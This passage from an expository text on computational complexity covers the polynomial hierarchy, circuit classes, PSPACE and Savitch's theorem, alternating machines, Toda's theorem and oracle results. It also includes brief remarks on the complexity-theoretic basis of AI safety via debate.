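The two ∃ quantifiers merge into one, which leaves k quantifiers. So S is in Σ_kP, and hence Σ_(k+1)P = Σ_kP. Swapping yes and no answers gives Π_(k+1)P = Π_kP. All four classes are equal, so the assumption of the theorem holds at level k + 1, and the same argument applies to every later level.

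In this case the hierarchy *collapses* to level k. It also collapses if Σ_kP = Σ_(k+1)P, because Π_kP lies inside Σ_(k+1)P, so the two classes at level k must be equal. At level one, the theorem implies that if NP = coNP, then PH = NP.

If P = NP, the hierarchy collapses further, to P. P is closed under swapping yes and no, so coNP also equals P. Then NP = coNP, and so PH = NP = P. Arora and Barak record that Richard Karp remarked on this possibility in 1972. With a fast algorithm for SAT, a judge could decide whether a formula has a shorter equivalent without hearing any claims or objections.

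The time this takes may rise steeply with the number of quantifiers. Suppose V takes n^2 steps and removing each quantifier squares the running time. A problem with one quantifier then takes n^4 steps, one with two takes n^8, and one with three takes n^16. For any fixed number k of quantifiers, the running time is polynomial. If the number of quantifiers grew with n, the exponent would grow too, and the argument would no longer give a polynomial-time algorithm.

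The reverse implication is not known to hold. P could differ from NP while NP equals coNP, and then the hierarchy would collapse to its first level without collapsing to P.

Most theorists believe that the hierarchy does not collapse, and they use this belief as a premise. Kabanets (2017) explains in *Lecture 7* that many theorems in the field have the form "X is true unless the hierarchy collapses", and that these theorems count as evidence for X. For example, graph isomorphism is not NP-complete unless the hierarchy collapses. Buchfuhrer gives another example from chip design, where programs for minimising formulas often call a subroutine that decides whether a formula is a tautology. Minimisation is complete for Σ_2P, so no polynomial-time algorithm that makes such calls can solve it in every case unless the hierarchy collapses. Designers still routinely minimise fairly large formulas,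 using heuristics that have no worst-case guarantee.

These theorems vary in strength. A collapse to level one implies a collapse to level five, so a statement that would force the hierarchy down to level one is harder to believe than one that would only force it down to level five. All of this evidence is conditional. Theorists have also built oracles relative to which the hierarchy is infinite, but that doesn't prove it is infinite without an oracle.

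The hierarchy as a whole probably has no complete problem. A complete problem would belong to some level k, and everything in PH would reduce to it, so PH would equal Σ_kP. Since PSPACE has complete problems, PH = PSPACE would also imply a collapse.

### Circuits and the class P/poly

Even if P ≠ NP, SAT might be easy in a weaker sense. There might be a small circuit that solves it for formulas of length 1,000, a different one for length 1,001, and so on, with no fast general method for finding them. P/poly is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose size grows at most polynomially with the input length.

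A *Boolean circuit* is a loop-free diagram of "and", "or" and "not" gates that takes a fixed number of input bits and produces an output. A problem is in P/poly if there is a polynomial p such that, for every n, some circuit with at most p(n) gates answers correctly on every input of length n. Equivalently, a polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem if it also receives an "advice" string that has polynomial length and depends only on n. The advice can be a description of the circuit.

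Every problem in P is in P/poly, since a circuit can compute the rows of a Cook–Levin table one after another. But P/poly also contains problems that no algorithm can solve. In one such problem, the answer is yes exactly when the input is a row of n strokes and the nth computer program eventually stops. A circuit needs only one bit of advice for each n, but no algorithm can compute that bit for every n.

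Despite this, P/poly is a small part of all possible problems. There are 2^(2^n) ways to assign yes or no to the strings of length n, and far fewer circuits of moderate size. So for n ≥ 100, almost all of these assignments need circuits with at least 2^n/(10n) gates. We cannot tell from this counting argument whether SAT needs circuits that large.

### The Karp–Lipton theorem

Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that the hierarchy would collapse if SAT had small circuits. Michael Sipser improved the result to its present form, that if NP is contained in P/poly, then PH = Σ_2P.

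It is enough to show that Π_2P is contained in Σ_2P. Swapping yes and no answers then gives the opposite inclusion, and the collapse theorem does the rest. So take the complete problem for Π_2P, which asks whether a claim of the form

∀u ∃v φ(u, v)

is true, where φ is a Boolean formula. The aim is to express the same claim with ∃ first.

1. For any fixed u, the question "Is there a v that makes φ(u, v) true?" is a SAT question. By assumption, circuits of polynomial size answer it.
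2. We can wire copies of the SAT circuits together to carry out the previous section's search for a satisfying assignment, one variable at a time. The result is a circuit D, still of polynomial size, that takes u as input and outputs a suitable v whenever one exists.
3. Now consider the claim ∃D ∀u φ(u, D(u)), in which D ranges over descriptions of circuits up to the size in step 2. A program can run D on u and evaluate φ in polynomial time, so this claim has the form required for Σ_2P.

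The two claims are equivalent. If ∀u ∃v φ(u, v) is true, the circuit from step 2 finds a suitable v for every u, so a good D exists. If it is false, some u has no suitable v. Whatever D outputs on this u, φ(u, D(u)) is false, so no D passes.

The proof does not have to show that D solves SAT correctly. A faulty D might miss a satisfying assignment, but it cannot make φ true when no satisfying assignment exists, because V evaluates φ on D's output. SAT can be checked this way because a yes answer comes with a certificate.

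In the original claim, the opponent objects first and the claimant then replies. In the new version, the claimant first publishes a method for answering every objection, and the opponent then looks for an objection that the method fails to answer. The claimant could always write out a table with a reply to each objection u, but the table might have exponentially many rows. Small circuits for SAT would compress it to polynomial length.

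The theorem assumes only that the circuits exist, so it does not conclude that P = NP. If a polynomial-time algorithm could construct them, it could also run them, and SAT would be in P. The "there exists" quantifier supplies the circuit without specifying how to find it. So if the hierarchy does not collapse to level two, the theorem gives a reason to think that no one-off effort, however large, could produce manageable circuits for SAT at every input length.

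### Randomised algorithms in level two

A problem is in the class BPP if a polynomial-time algorithm that tosses coins answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. The probability is over the coin tosses only, so the algorithm has to do well on the hardest inputs too. The figure 2/3 is arbitrary, because running the algorithm many times and taking the majority answer reduces the probability of error to 2^(-n) or less on inputs of length n, while the total running time stays polynomial.

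Nobody knows whether BPP is contained in NP. An accepting run is not a certificate, because some coin flips may lead the algorithm to accept an input it should reject. But Sipser and Péter Gács showed that BPP is contained in Σ_2P ∩ Π_2P.

The proof turns "nearly all coin sequences" into a claim with two quantifiers. Suppose that the input has length 100, the algorithm tosses 1,000 coins, and its probability of error is at most 2^(-100). If the right answer is yes, almost all of the 2^1000 coin sequences lead it to accept. If the right answer is no, at most a fraction 2^(-100) of them do. To *shift* a sequence r by another sequence s, reverse the coins of r at the positions where s has heads. The claim is then:

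There are 11 shifts such that, for every coin sequence r, the algorithm accepts on at least one of the 11 shifted versions of r.

- If the right answer is yes, choose the shifts at random. For a given r, the chance that all 11 shifted versions lead to rejection is at most (2^(-100))^11 = 2^(-1100). There are 2^1000 sequences r, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 2^(-100). Some choice of shifts therefore works for all of them.
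- If the right answer is no, each shift gives an accepting version for at most a fraction 2^(-100) of the sequences r. Eleven shifts together account for at most 11 × 2^(-100) of them, so almost every r refutes the claim.

The same calculation works for all sufficiently long inputs, with the number of shifts growing polynomially. This puts BPP in Σ_2P. Since we can reverse a randomised algorithm's answers without changing its probability of error, BPP is in Π_2P as well. If P = NP, all of PH would equal P, so coin tossing would add nothing to what a polynomial-time algorithm can decide.

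Leonard Adleman proved that BPP is also contained in P/poly. We can reduce the probability of error to 2^(-(n+1)), so that for each input of length n, at most that fraction of coin sequences gives a wrong answer. There are only 2^n such inputs, so at most half of the sequences give a wrong answer on at least one of them. At least one sequence is therefore right for every input of length n, and we can build it into a circuit. If SAT were in BPP, every problem in NP would then have small circuits, and by the Karp–Lipton theorem the hierarchy would collapse to level two. So a judge who tosses coins but gets no help from a prover probably cannot decide SAT in polynomial time.

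## PSPACE: unlimited time in limited memory

Someone with unlimited time and a small notepad can decide SAT without a prover by trying every assignment and erasing each one before writing down the next. For a formula with 100 variables, the notepad never holds more than 100 bits and the working for one evaluation. A machine can likewise reuse the same memory for each assignment, but every step adds to its running time.

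*PSPACE* is the class of decision problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve using at most p(n) cells of memory on inputs of length n, for some polynomial p, with no limit on running time. Input cells do not count toward the memory limit, and each remaining cell the machine uses counts once, however often it is overwritten. P lies inside PSPACE because a machine with a fixed number of tapes can reach at most a fixed number of new cells at each step, so in polynomial time it can use only polynomial memory.

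### Between the hierarchy and EXP

PSPACE contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. Take a problem S in Σ_2P, where x is in S exactly when ∃u ∀v V(x, u, v) = 1. An algorithm can go through every u in an outer loop and every v in an inner loop, running V on each pair, and accept if some u makes V output 1 for every v. At any moment it stores one u, one v and V's working, which takes polynomial memory because V runs in polynomial time. For k quantifiers, the algorithm nests k loops and stores k strings of length at most p(n).

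Here k can grow with the input, because k × p(n) is still a polynomial when k is a polynomial in n. But the argument that P = NP implies PH = P needs a fixed k.

To prove that PSPACE lies inside EXP, we count *configurations*. A configuration is a complete snapshot of a machine, consisting of its internal state, head positions and memory contents. Suppose a machine has 20 states, an input of 100 symbols and 30 memory cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. It has at most 20 × 100 × 30 × 2^30 configurations, or about 6 × 10^13. If a deterministic machine returned to an earlier configuration, it would repeat the same steps forever. A deterministic machine that always stops therefore never repeats a configuration, so one of this size must stop within about 6 × 10^13 steps. In general, a machine with S cells has at most 2^(cS) configurations for some constant c, provided S is at least log n. When S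 is polynomial in n, this bound is 2 raised to a polynomial, so PSPACE ⊆ EXP. Since PH ⊆ PSPACE, we have PH ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP.

### Evaluating a quantified formula

*TQBF* is the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula is true when every variable in it has a quantifier. The number of alternations can be as large as the number of variables, so the problem isn't confined to any fixed level of the hierarchy. Take

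∃x ∀y ∃z (x or y) and (not y or z) and (y or not z).

A recursive algorithm removes the first quantifier and tries both values of its variable, 0 and then 1. The original formula is true if at least one of the two resulting formulas is true when the quantifier is "there exists", or if both are true when it is "for all". The algorithm can skip the second value when the first settles the answer, so here it evaluates five of the eight assignments.

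| x | y | z | Formula | What the algorithm concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | false | Try z = 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | false | No z works for y = 0, so x = 0 fails |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | true | y = 0 is settled; try y = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | false | Try z = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | true | x = 1 works for both values of y |

The formula is true: choose x = 1, and after seeing y, choose z = y.

The algorithm doesn't need to keep this table. The version in *PSPACE-completeness, Savitch's Theorem* (Beame, 2016) stores only the current assignment and the number of the variable it is working on. Since it always tries 0 first, a stored 1 means that it has already tried 0 for that variable and that trying 0 did not settle the answer. A formula with n variables can take 2^n evaluations, but each one reuses the same memory, so TQBF is in PSPACE.

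### The halving recursion and Savitch's theorem

A nondeterministic machine accepts if some sequence of permitted moves leads to acceptance. *NPSPACE* is the class of problems that such machines can solve in polynomial memory. For an NP problem, an ordinary machine can try every sequence of moves in turn in polynomial memory, because each one is short enough to write down. An NPSPACE machine may run for an exponential number of steps, so even one sequence might not fit in memory.

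In 1970, Walter Savitch found a way to avoid this. We ask whether the machine can get from configuration A to configuration B in at most 2^i steps, and call this question Reach(A, B, i).

1. If i = 0, answer yes if A and B are the same or one permitted move leads from A to B. Otherwise answer no.
2. If i is larger, go through every possible midpoint M. For each one, work out Reach(A, M, i − 1). If the answer is yes, erase the working and use the same cells to work out Reach(M, B, i − 1). If both answers are yes, answer yes.
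3. If no midpoint works, answer no.

The procedure is correct because every path of at most 2^i steps has a midpoint with at most 2^(i−1) steps on each side.

Each unfinished call must store A, B, the current M, and which half it is checking. A path of up to 2^20 steps, about a million, needs 20 halvings, so the procedure stores about 60 configurations at a time instead of a million.

A machine with S cells has at most 2^(cS) configurations, and a shortest path never visits one twice, so i = cS is large enough. The recursion has about cS levels, each storing a few configurations of length proportional to S, so the total memory is proportional to S^2. This proves *Savitch's theorem*, that an ordinary machine can do with memory of order S^2 whatever a nondeterministic machine can do with memory S, again provided that S is at least log n. The square of a polynomial is a polynomial, so PSPACE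 = NPSPACE. Nobody has found a comparable result for time, where the corresponding question is whether P = NP.

Savitch's method is slow, however. Each level may try 2^(cS) midpoints with two calls each, so cS levels take roughly 2^(c^2 S^2) steps. Bun (2023), in *Savitch’s Theorem, PSPACE, PSPACE-Completeness*, also gives a faster method, which draws the entire map of configurations and searches it for a path. That takes only 2^(O(S)) steps, but storing the map takes exponential memory. Savitch's method avoids storing the map because it discards intermediate answers and recomputes them when needed.

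Beame lists two questions about real systems that are complete for PSPACE: whether some sequence of allowed actions reaches a goal, and whether a computer system can get into a bad state. A system with n switches has 2^n states, so the shortest route to a bad state may be exponentially long even when the system's description is short. Someone who knows the route might be unable to write it down for a judge.

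### Why TQBF is complete

Suppose a machine solves some problem in PSPACE, and each of its configurations takes m bits to write down. We want a formula F_i(A, B) that is true exactly when the machine can get from A to B in at most 2^i steps. For i = 0, the clauses from the Cook–Levin proof can express a single step. For larger i, the obvious attempt is

F_i(A, B) = ∃M [F_(i−1)(A, M) and F_(i−1)(M, B)].

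This has the right meaning, but it contains two copies of F_(i−1), each of which contains two copies of F_(i−2), and so on. Twenty levels would need over a million copies of the one-step formula. Since i grows in proportion to m, the full formula would be exponentially long, too long for a polynomial-time reduction to output.

The solution is to use a "for all" that ranges over the two halves:

F_i(A, B) = ∃M ∀C ∀D [if (C, D) = (A, M) or (C, D) = (M, B), then F_(i−1)(C, D)].

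If (C, D) is neither of the two halves, the "if" condition is false and the bracket is automatically true. So the formula still requires a path for both halves, and nothing else, but F_(i−1) now appears only once. Each of the about m levels adds a piece of length proportional to m, so the total length is of order m^2. If we use fresh variables at every level, we can also move all the quantifiers to the front without changing the meaning.

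We then substitute the starting configuration for A and the accepting configuration for B. The machine can erase its memory before accepting, so there is only one accepting configuration. The resulting formula is true exactly when the machine accepts x, and a program can write it out in polynomial time. Every problem in PSPACE therefore reduces to TQBF.

### How far recomputation can go

A machine that runs for t steps uses at most about t memory cells, and recomputing results instead of storing them can reduce this. In 1975, John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant lowered the bound to about t/log t. The next general improvement for machines with several tapes came fifty years later, when Williams (2025) proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that memory of order √(t log t) is enough. For a run of 10^12 steps, ignoring constant factors, the new bound is about 6 million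 cells, down from 25 billion.

The proof cuts the run into blocks of b steps. Each block depends on the contents of a few stretches of tape, each left by an earlier block. Tracing these dependencies back from the last block gives a tree about t/b levels high, with a value of about b bits at each node. Evaluating the tree in the straightforward way takes about b bits per level, or t bits in total, which saves no memory. But James Cook and Ian Mertz had recently found a method that needs only about b + (t/b) log b bits, because the levels share their main working memory. Choosing b near √(t log t) balances the two terms.

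According to Williams, researchers had commonly believed for decades that no general method could reduce memory to t^(1−ε) for any fixed ε > 0, and some had proved theorems on that assumption. The result doesn't yet cover every machine that can fetch any memory cell directly. It also falls well short of separating P from PSPACE. A separation would follow by the same kind of argument if memory t^ε were enough for every ε > 0.

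### The halving recursion as a game

*Lecture 29*, from a course at the University of Washington, turns the halving recursion into a game. Player I claims to have a path from A to B and names a midpoint M. Player II, who doubts the claim, picks one of the two halves, and they repeat the process on that half. After i rounds, Player I wins if the two remaining configurations are the same or one step apart.

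If there is a path of at most 2^i steps, Player I wins by naming the midpoint of an actual path each time. If there is no such path, at least one half has no path of the required length, whatever M Player I names, and Player II wins by always picking such a half.

A dispute about a computation of 10^12 steps takes 40 rounds, after which the judge has to check only one step. This is why safety researchers are interested in debates with polynomially many rounds. But in every round, Player II has to pick a half for which Player I's claim is false. If Player II picks the wrong half even once, Player I may be able to defend that half honestly to the end, and the judge will accept a false claim. Finding the right half to challenge can be as hard as answering the original question.

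### Games of polynomial length

Many other two-player games are in PSPACE. A game is in PSPACE if its positions, including any history that matters, have polynomial length, a program can list the legal moves and recognise a win in polynomial time, and play always ends after polynomially many moves. To decide whether the first player can force a win, an algorithm explores the tree of possible games one line of play at a time. A position is winning for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is losing for the opponent. The algorithm stores only the current line and which moves it has tried along it.

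A winning strategy, by contrast, can be far too long to serve as a certificate. If the opponent has two options at each of 50 turns, the strategy must cover 2^50 lines of play. Shimon Even and Robert Tarjan suggested in 1976 that games are harder than puzzles because the initiative can shift back and forth between the players (quoted in Arora and Barak 2012, *Space complexity*).

In *generalized geography*, two players take turns moving a token along the arrows of a network. The token may not return to a point it has already visited, and a player who cannot move loses. The name comes from a children's game in which each place name must begin with the last letter of the one before. No game can last longer than the number of points, so deciding who wins is in PSPACE. Thomas Schaefer proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete by a reduction from TQBF, which Lichtenstein and Sipser describe in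 *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard* (1980).

The network contains a diamond for each variable, with one side for "true" and the other for "false". The token goes through the diamonds in order. The ∃-player chooses the side for each variable with "there exists", and the ∀-player for each variable with "for all". The bottom of the last diamond leads, after an extra point if necessary to get the turns right, to a choice of clause:

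1. The ∀-player moves to a clause, claiming that it is false.
2. The ∃-player picks one option from that clause and moves to a point with a single arrow, which leads back to the corresponding side of a diamond.
3. If the token has already visited that side, the option is true under the players' choices, and the ∀-player is stuck.
4. If not, the ∀-player moves there. The only way out is the bottom of the diamond, which the token has already visited, so the ∃-player is stuck.

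In the formula above, suppose the players have chosen x = 1, y = 0 and z = 0. If the ∀-player picks the clause "y or not z", the ∃-player points to "not z" and wins. If z were 1 instead, both options would lead to unvisited points and the ∃-player would lose. So the ∃-player can force a win exactly when the quantified formula is true.

In Hex, two players take turns claiming cells of a board, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. Even and Tarjan generalised the game to arbitrary networks, where one player tries to link two given points and the other tries to stop this. They showed that deciding which player can force a win is PSPACE-complete. Players keep every point they claim, so the game lasts at most as many moves as there are points.

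The condition on length matters for other board games. Lichtenstein and Sipser built Go positions on an n by n board that force both players to imitate a game of geography. A large group of white stones has one way out, which leads into corridors laid out like the network. Go is therefore *PSPACE-hard*, which means that every problem in PSPACE reduces to it. But they could not show that Go is in PSPACE, because captures free up points for new stones, so they had no polynomial bound on the number of moves. The rules of checkers don't set such a bound either. J. M. Robson showed in 1984, as Fortnow recounts, that checkers on an n by n board is complete for EXP.

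### Alternating machines

*Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) defines the *alternating machine*, which covers all these games. Each configuration with several permitted moves is either existential or universal. An existential configuration leads to acceptance if at least one of its successors does, and a universal one if all of them do. A nondeterministic machine is the special case with no universal configurations. The running time is the length of the longest sequence of moves, not the total over all sequences.

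**Theorem.** The problems that alternating machines solve in polynomial time are exactly the problems in PSPACE.

- To carry out a computation that uses memory S, an alternating machine plays the path game. It chooses each midpoint with an existential move and one of the halves with a universal move. There are about S rounds, and writing down a midpoint takes about S steps, so the total time is of order S^2.
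- In the other direction, an ordinary machine explores the tree of moves. It stores the current configuration and the list of choices that led to it. If every line has at most T moves, both take memory of order T.

If an alternating machine may switch between existential and universal moves only a fixed number of times, polynomial time gives the levels of the polynomial hierarchy instead. With polynomial memory and unlimited time, alternating machines solve exactly the problems in EXP. Checkers matches this second case, since a position fits in polynomial memory but a game can last more than a polynomial number of moves.

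Fortnow describes the theorem in terms of two players who alternate writing bits for a polynomial number of turns. A fixed polynomial-time judge then reads everything they wrote and names the winner. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is always in PSPACE, and for some judges it is PSPACE-complete. One such judge treats the bits as values for the variables in a quantified formula and evaluates the formula.

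### Counting certificates

A counting problem asks how many certificates an input has, rather than whether one exists. The class *#P* (pronounced "sharp P") contains the functions that count, for each input x, the strings w of length p(n) that a polynomial-time verifier accepts. For example, the formula (a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c) has two satisfying assignments out of eight. Because these functions output numbers instead of yes or no, we compare #P with classes of decision problems by using P^#P, the class of decision problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an oracle for a function in #P.

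Anyone who knows exactly how many satisfying assignments a formula has also knows whether it is satisfiable. Counting can be hard even when the yes-or-no question is easy. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a group of people can each take a different job that suits them, but Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that counting the ways to fill all the jobs is as hard as counting satisfying assignments.

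P^#P lies inside PSPACE. Whenever the algorithm queries the oracle for a count, a machine can go through all 2^p(n) strings, run the verifier on each, and keep a tally of those it accepts. The tally needs at most p(n) + 1 binary digits, and the machine can reuse the same memory for each run of the verifier.

Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that P^#P contains the entire polynomial hierarchy, so

PH ⊆ P^#P ⊆ PSPACE.

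This was surprising because one count seems to have little to do with a sequence of claims, objections and replies. *A Simple Proof of Toda's Theorem* (Fortnow, 2009) gives a proof in two parts.

The first part replaces quantifiers with coin tosses and questions about whether a count is odd. Valiant and Vijay Vazirani had found a randomised procedure that turns a formula into a list of new ones. If the original is unsatisfiable, so are all the new formulas. If it is satisfiable, with high probability at least one of the new formulas has exactly one satisfying assignment. An algorithm can therefore decide SAT, with a small chance of error, by asking whether any formula on the list has an odd number of satisfying assignments. The same method works when the algorithm already has an oracle for such questions, and a second oracle of this kind adds nothing to the first. The method can therefore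 remove the quantifiers of any level of the hierarchy.

The second part removes the coin tosses. For each coin sequence r, the algorithm accepts if some count f(r) is odd, and we need to know how many sequences lead it to accept. Adding up all the f(r) is no use, because the total reveals only whether the number of accepting sequences is odd. The proof first applies the polynomial

g(m) = 3m^2 − 2m^3

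to each count. If m is even, g(m) is a multiple of 4, and if m is odd, g(m) is 1 more than a multiple of 4. For instance, g(2) = −4 and g(3) = −27 = 4 × (−7) + 1. Applying g again gives the same pattern with 16 in place of 4, then with 256, and so on. After a few rounds, this number is larger than the number of coin sequences. Each accepting sequence then contributes 1 to the remainder of the total, and every other sequence contributes 0. The remainder is therefore exactly the number of accepting sequences, and a polynomial-time algorithm can get the total from a #P oracle.

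Approximate counting is probably much easier than exact counting. Stockmeyer showed that a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for a problem in Σ_2P can estimate any function in #P to within a factor of 1 + 1/q(n), for any polynomial q. If the algorithm may toss coins, an NP oracle is enough. But Toda's theorem implies that if exact counting were possible within some level of the hierarchy, the hierarchy would collapse. So in the worst case, it is probably much easier to establish that a formula has about a million satisfying assignments than that it has exactly 1,048,576.

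## What is proved and what is only believed about separations

The classes defined so far form a chain:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ Σ_2P ⊆ Σ_3P ⊆ ... ⊆ PH ⊆ P^#P ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP.

The symbol ⊆ allows two classes to be equal. An inclusion is *strict*, written ⊊, if the larger class contains a problem that the smaller one lacks. Nobody has proved that any inclusion between P and PSPACE is strict. No proof rules out a judge working alone deciding TQBF in polynomial time, which would make every class from P to PSPACE equal. Hardly any theorist believes these classes are equal, but the only separation they have proved along the chain is between its ends, P ≠ EXP.

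### A problem in EXP that is not in P

The proof constructs a problem, D, on which every fast program makes at least one mistake. The input to D is the text of a program M, and n is the length of that text. The right answer is no if M, run on its own text, answers yes within 2^n steps, and yes otherwise.

D is in EXP, because a machine can imitate 2^n steps of M in time 2 to a polynomial in n. Suppose some program M decides D in at most n^10 steps. We can pad the text of M with comments, which don't affect what it does, until it is at least 59 symbols long. From that length on, n^10 is smaller than 2^n, so M finishes within 2^n steps when it runs on its own text. The right answer is then the opposite of the one M gives, so M does not decide D. The same argument works for any other exponent, with enough padding.

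This is a *diagonal argument*, and the general result is the *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It implies, for example, that programs can decide some problems in n^3 steps but not in n^2.

If P = PSPACE and PSPACE = EXP, then P = EXP, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. So at least one of P ≠ PSPACE and PSPACE ≠ EXP is true. Most theorists think both are true, but this argument doesn't prove either one in particular.

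The obvious attempt to prove P ≠ NP in the same way fails. We would need one problem in NP that every polynomial-time program gets wrong on some input. The problem's verifier has some fixed running time, say n^5, which is too short to run an n^6 program to the end. D avoids this difficulty because 2^n eventually exceeds every polynomial.

### More memory also solves more problems

The *space hierarchy theorem* applies the diagonal argument to memory. If g grows faster than f, by however little, then some problem is solvable with memory g and not with memory f. (This holds for all the usual bounds, provided they are at least log n.)

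L is the class of problems solvable with working memory proportional to log n. A machine with this much memory has only polynomially many configurations, so L lies inside P. The theorem shows that L ≠ PSPACE, so L ≠ P or P ≠ PSPACE, but again nobody knows which. It also shows that PSPACE differs from EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory bounded by 2 raised to a polynomial in n. EXP lies between PSPACE and EXPSPACE, so it differs from at least one of them.

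### What Williams's simulation adds

The space hierarchy theorem also turns Williams's simulation of time t in memory of order √(t log t) into a lower bound on time. Suppose machines with several tapes could decide every problem solvable with memory proportional to n in n^1.9 steps. The simulation would then solve each one with memory of order √(n^1.9 log n), which is n^0.95 times a small factor. This grows more slowly than n, contradicting the space hierarchy theorem. So some problem solvable with memory proportional to n takes more than n^1.9 steps, and the same holds for every exponent below 2.

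With the older bound of t/log t, this argument gave a lower bound of only about n log n steps. For an input of a million symbols, ignoring constant factors, the lower bound rises from about 2 × 10^7 steps to nearly 10^12. Williams describes this as "a little progress" on P versus PSPACE.

The square-root simulation is only a little progress toward P ≠ PSPACE, because that separation requires a problem in PSPACE that exceeds *every* polynomial time limit. A problem that needs more than n^10 steps would not be enough, since P also contains such problems. The simulation runs an n^10-time algorithm in memory of about n^5, but PSPACE already allows n^5. If memory t^ε were enough to simulate time t for every ε > 0, then taking ε = 1/20 would let the same algorithm run in memory n^0.5. Every other problem in P would also fit in memory n^0.5, with ε chosen to suit its exponent. The space hierarchy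 theorem would then give a problem in PSPACE that lies outside P. The square-root bound is too weak for this argument, and it has no direct bearing on P versus NP.

### What would follow from what

Although the separations are open, theorists know a good deal about how they depend on one another. In the table, "infinite" means that the hierarchy does not collapse.

| If | Then | Reason |
|---|---|---|
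| P = NP | PH = P, but PSPACE may still be larger | The collapse argument removes any fixed number of quantifiers, and TQBF has no fixed number |
| P ≠ NP | P ≠ PSPACE, but PH may still collapse | NP lies inside PSPACE, and NP might still equal coNP |
| PH = PSPACE | PH collapses | TQBF would be in some Σ_kP, and every problem in PSPACE reduces to it |
| PH is infinite | PH ≠ PSPACE and P ≠ NP | Either equality would make the hierarchy collapse |
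| P = PSPACE | PH = P and PSPACE ≠ EXP | PH lies between P and PSPACE, and P ≠ EXP |
| PSPACE = EXP | P ≠ PSPACE | P ≠ EXP |

P ≠ PSPACE is the safest of the unproved separations, since it follows from P ≠ NP, which follows from an infinite polynomial hierarchy. PH ≠ PSPACE is a stronger assumption than P ≠ PSPACE and a weaker one than an infinite hierarchy.

### Reading "#P ⊊ PSPACE"

Writers can easily put a strict inclusion by habit where only inclusion is proved. *AI safety via debate* (section 2.2) includes among its examples of PSPACE problems counting an exponentially large collection of objects, each of which a program can check in polynomial time. It adds that such problems are also in the smaller class "#P ⊊ PSPACE".

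This formula has two mistakes. #P contains functions, while PSPACE contains yes-or-no problems, so one cannot be a subset of the other. P^#P is the class to compare with PSPACE.

The other mistake is the claim that the inclusion is strict. If P = PSPACE, then P^#P, which lies between them, equals both. A proof that P^#P ≠ PSPACE would therefore also prove P ≠ PSPACE. So would a proof that #P is strictly contained in the class of *functions* computable in polynomial memory whose values have polynomial length.

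The correct statement, P^#P ⊆ PSPACE, is all that Irving and colleagues need. Their example is counting the primes of up to n bits, which a machine can do in polynomial memory. Their theorem about debate doesn't depend on the slip either. But in the abstract they contrast debate, which can answer any question in PSPACE, with direct judging, which "answers only NP questions". This is a real difference in power only if NP ≠ PSPACE, which is also unproved.

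### Why diagonal arguments are not enough

In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay explained why methods like the diagonal argument had failed to settle P versus NP. A proof *relativizes* if it still works when every machine in it is given the same oracle. The proof that P ≠ EXP relativizes because the machine for D can run M with an oracle by passing M's queries to its own copy of the oracle. So P differs from EXP relative to every oracle.

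Baker, Gill and Solovay found an oracle A relative to which P = NP and an oracle B relative to which P ≠ NP. We can take A to be TQBF.

1. Suppose a problem has certificates that a polynomial-time algorithm can check with queries to TQBF. A machine with polynomial memory can try every certificate, and it can evaluate the quantified formulas itself instead of making the queries. So the problem is in PSPACE.
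2. Every problem in PSPACE reduces to TQBF, so a polynomial-time algorithm with this oracle can solve it with one query.
3. Relative to TQBF, then, P and NP both equal PSPACE.

The construction of B relies on the fact that a program can learn about an oracle only by querying it. The input is a row of n strokes, and the question is whether B contains any string of length n. If it does, that string is a certificate, which a program can check with a single query. But without a certificate, when n is 100, a program that makes n^3 queries can check only a million of the roughly 10^30 strings of that length.

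We build B by going through all polynomial-time programs in turn. For each one, we choose a length n so large that the program cannot query all 2^n strings of length n and no earlier program queried any string that long. We run the program on n strokes and answer no to each query about a string of length n or more. If the program answers that B has no string of length n, we add to B one that it did not query. If it answers that B has one, we leave that length empty. Either way the program is wrong about whether B has a string of length n, so relative to B this problem is in NP and not in P.

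A relativizing proof that P = NP would also show that P = NP relative to B, which is false. A relativizing proof that P ≠ NP would also show that P ≠ NP relative to A, where the two classes are equal. Any proof that settles the question must therefore use some fact about computation that may no longer hold when machines are given an oracle.

### Oracles that make the hierarchy infinite

Theorists have also built oracles relative to which no two levels of the polynomial hierarchy are equal. The method translates quantifiers into gates of a circuit whose input bits are the oracle's answers. A "there exists" over strings becomes an "or" gate with one branch for each string, and a "for all" becomes an "and" gate. A problem at level k then gives a circuit with about k layers of gates. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser pointed out this connection in 1981. To separate two neighbouring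 levels relative to an oracle, it is enough to find a function that small circuits can compute with one extra layer of gates but not without it.

Andrew Yao and Johan Håstad proved strong enough bounds in the mid-1980s, and Håstad's thesis works out the consequences for the hierarchy. The oracles in these results are specially constructed. A random oracle, where a coin toss decides whether each string belongs to the set, requires a harder theorem: every small circuit with too few layers must be wrong on close to half of all inputs, not just on some input. Rossman, Servedio and Tan proved this in *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* (2015) and concluded that the hierarchy is infinite relative to a random oracle with probability 1.

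Ronald Book proved that if the polynomial hierarchy collapses relative to a random oracle, it also collapses without one. A collapse relative to a random oracle would therefore have settled the actual question. The hierarchy does not collapse relative to a random oracle, but nobody has proved the converse of Book's theorem, so it could still collapse without an oracle.

Oracle results are weak evidence about what is true without an oracle. The polynomial hierarchy collapses to P relative to TQBF, but does not collapse relative to some other oracles. Even a statement that is true relative to almost every oracle can be false without one. Charles Bennett and John Gill suggested in 1981 that this would not happen, but they were later refuted by IP = PSPACE, a theorem about judges who toss coins and question a prover. The equality is true without an oracle and false relative to almost all of them.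 In a newer example, reported in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Adam Bouland and colleagues built an oracle relative to which some problems that quantum computers can solve in polynomial time are not in IP. Without an oracle, all such problems are in IP.

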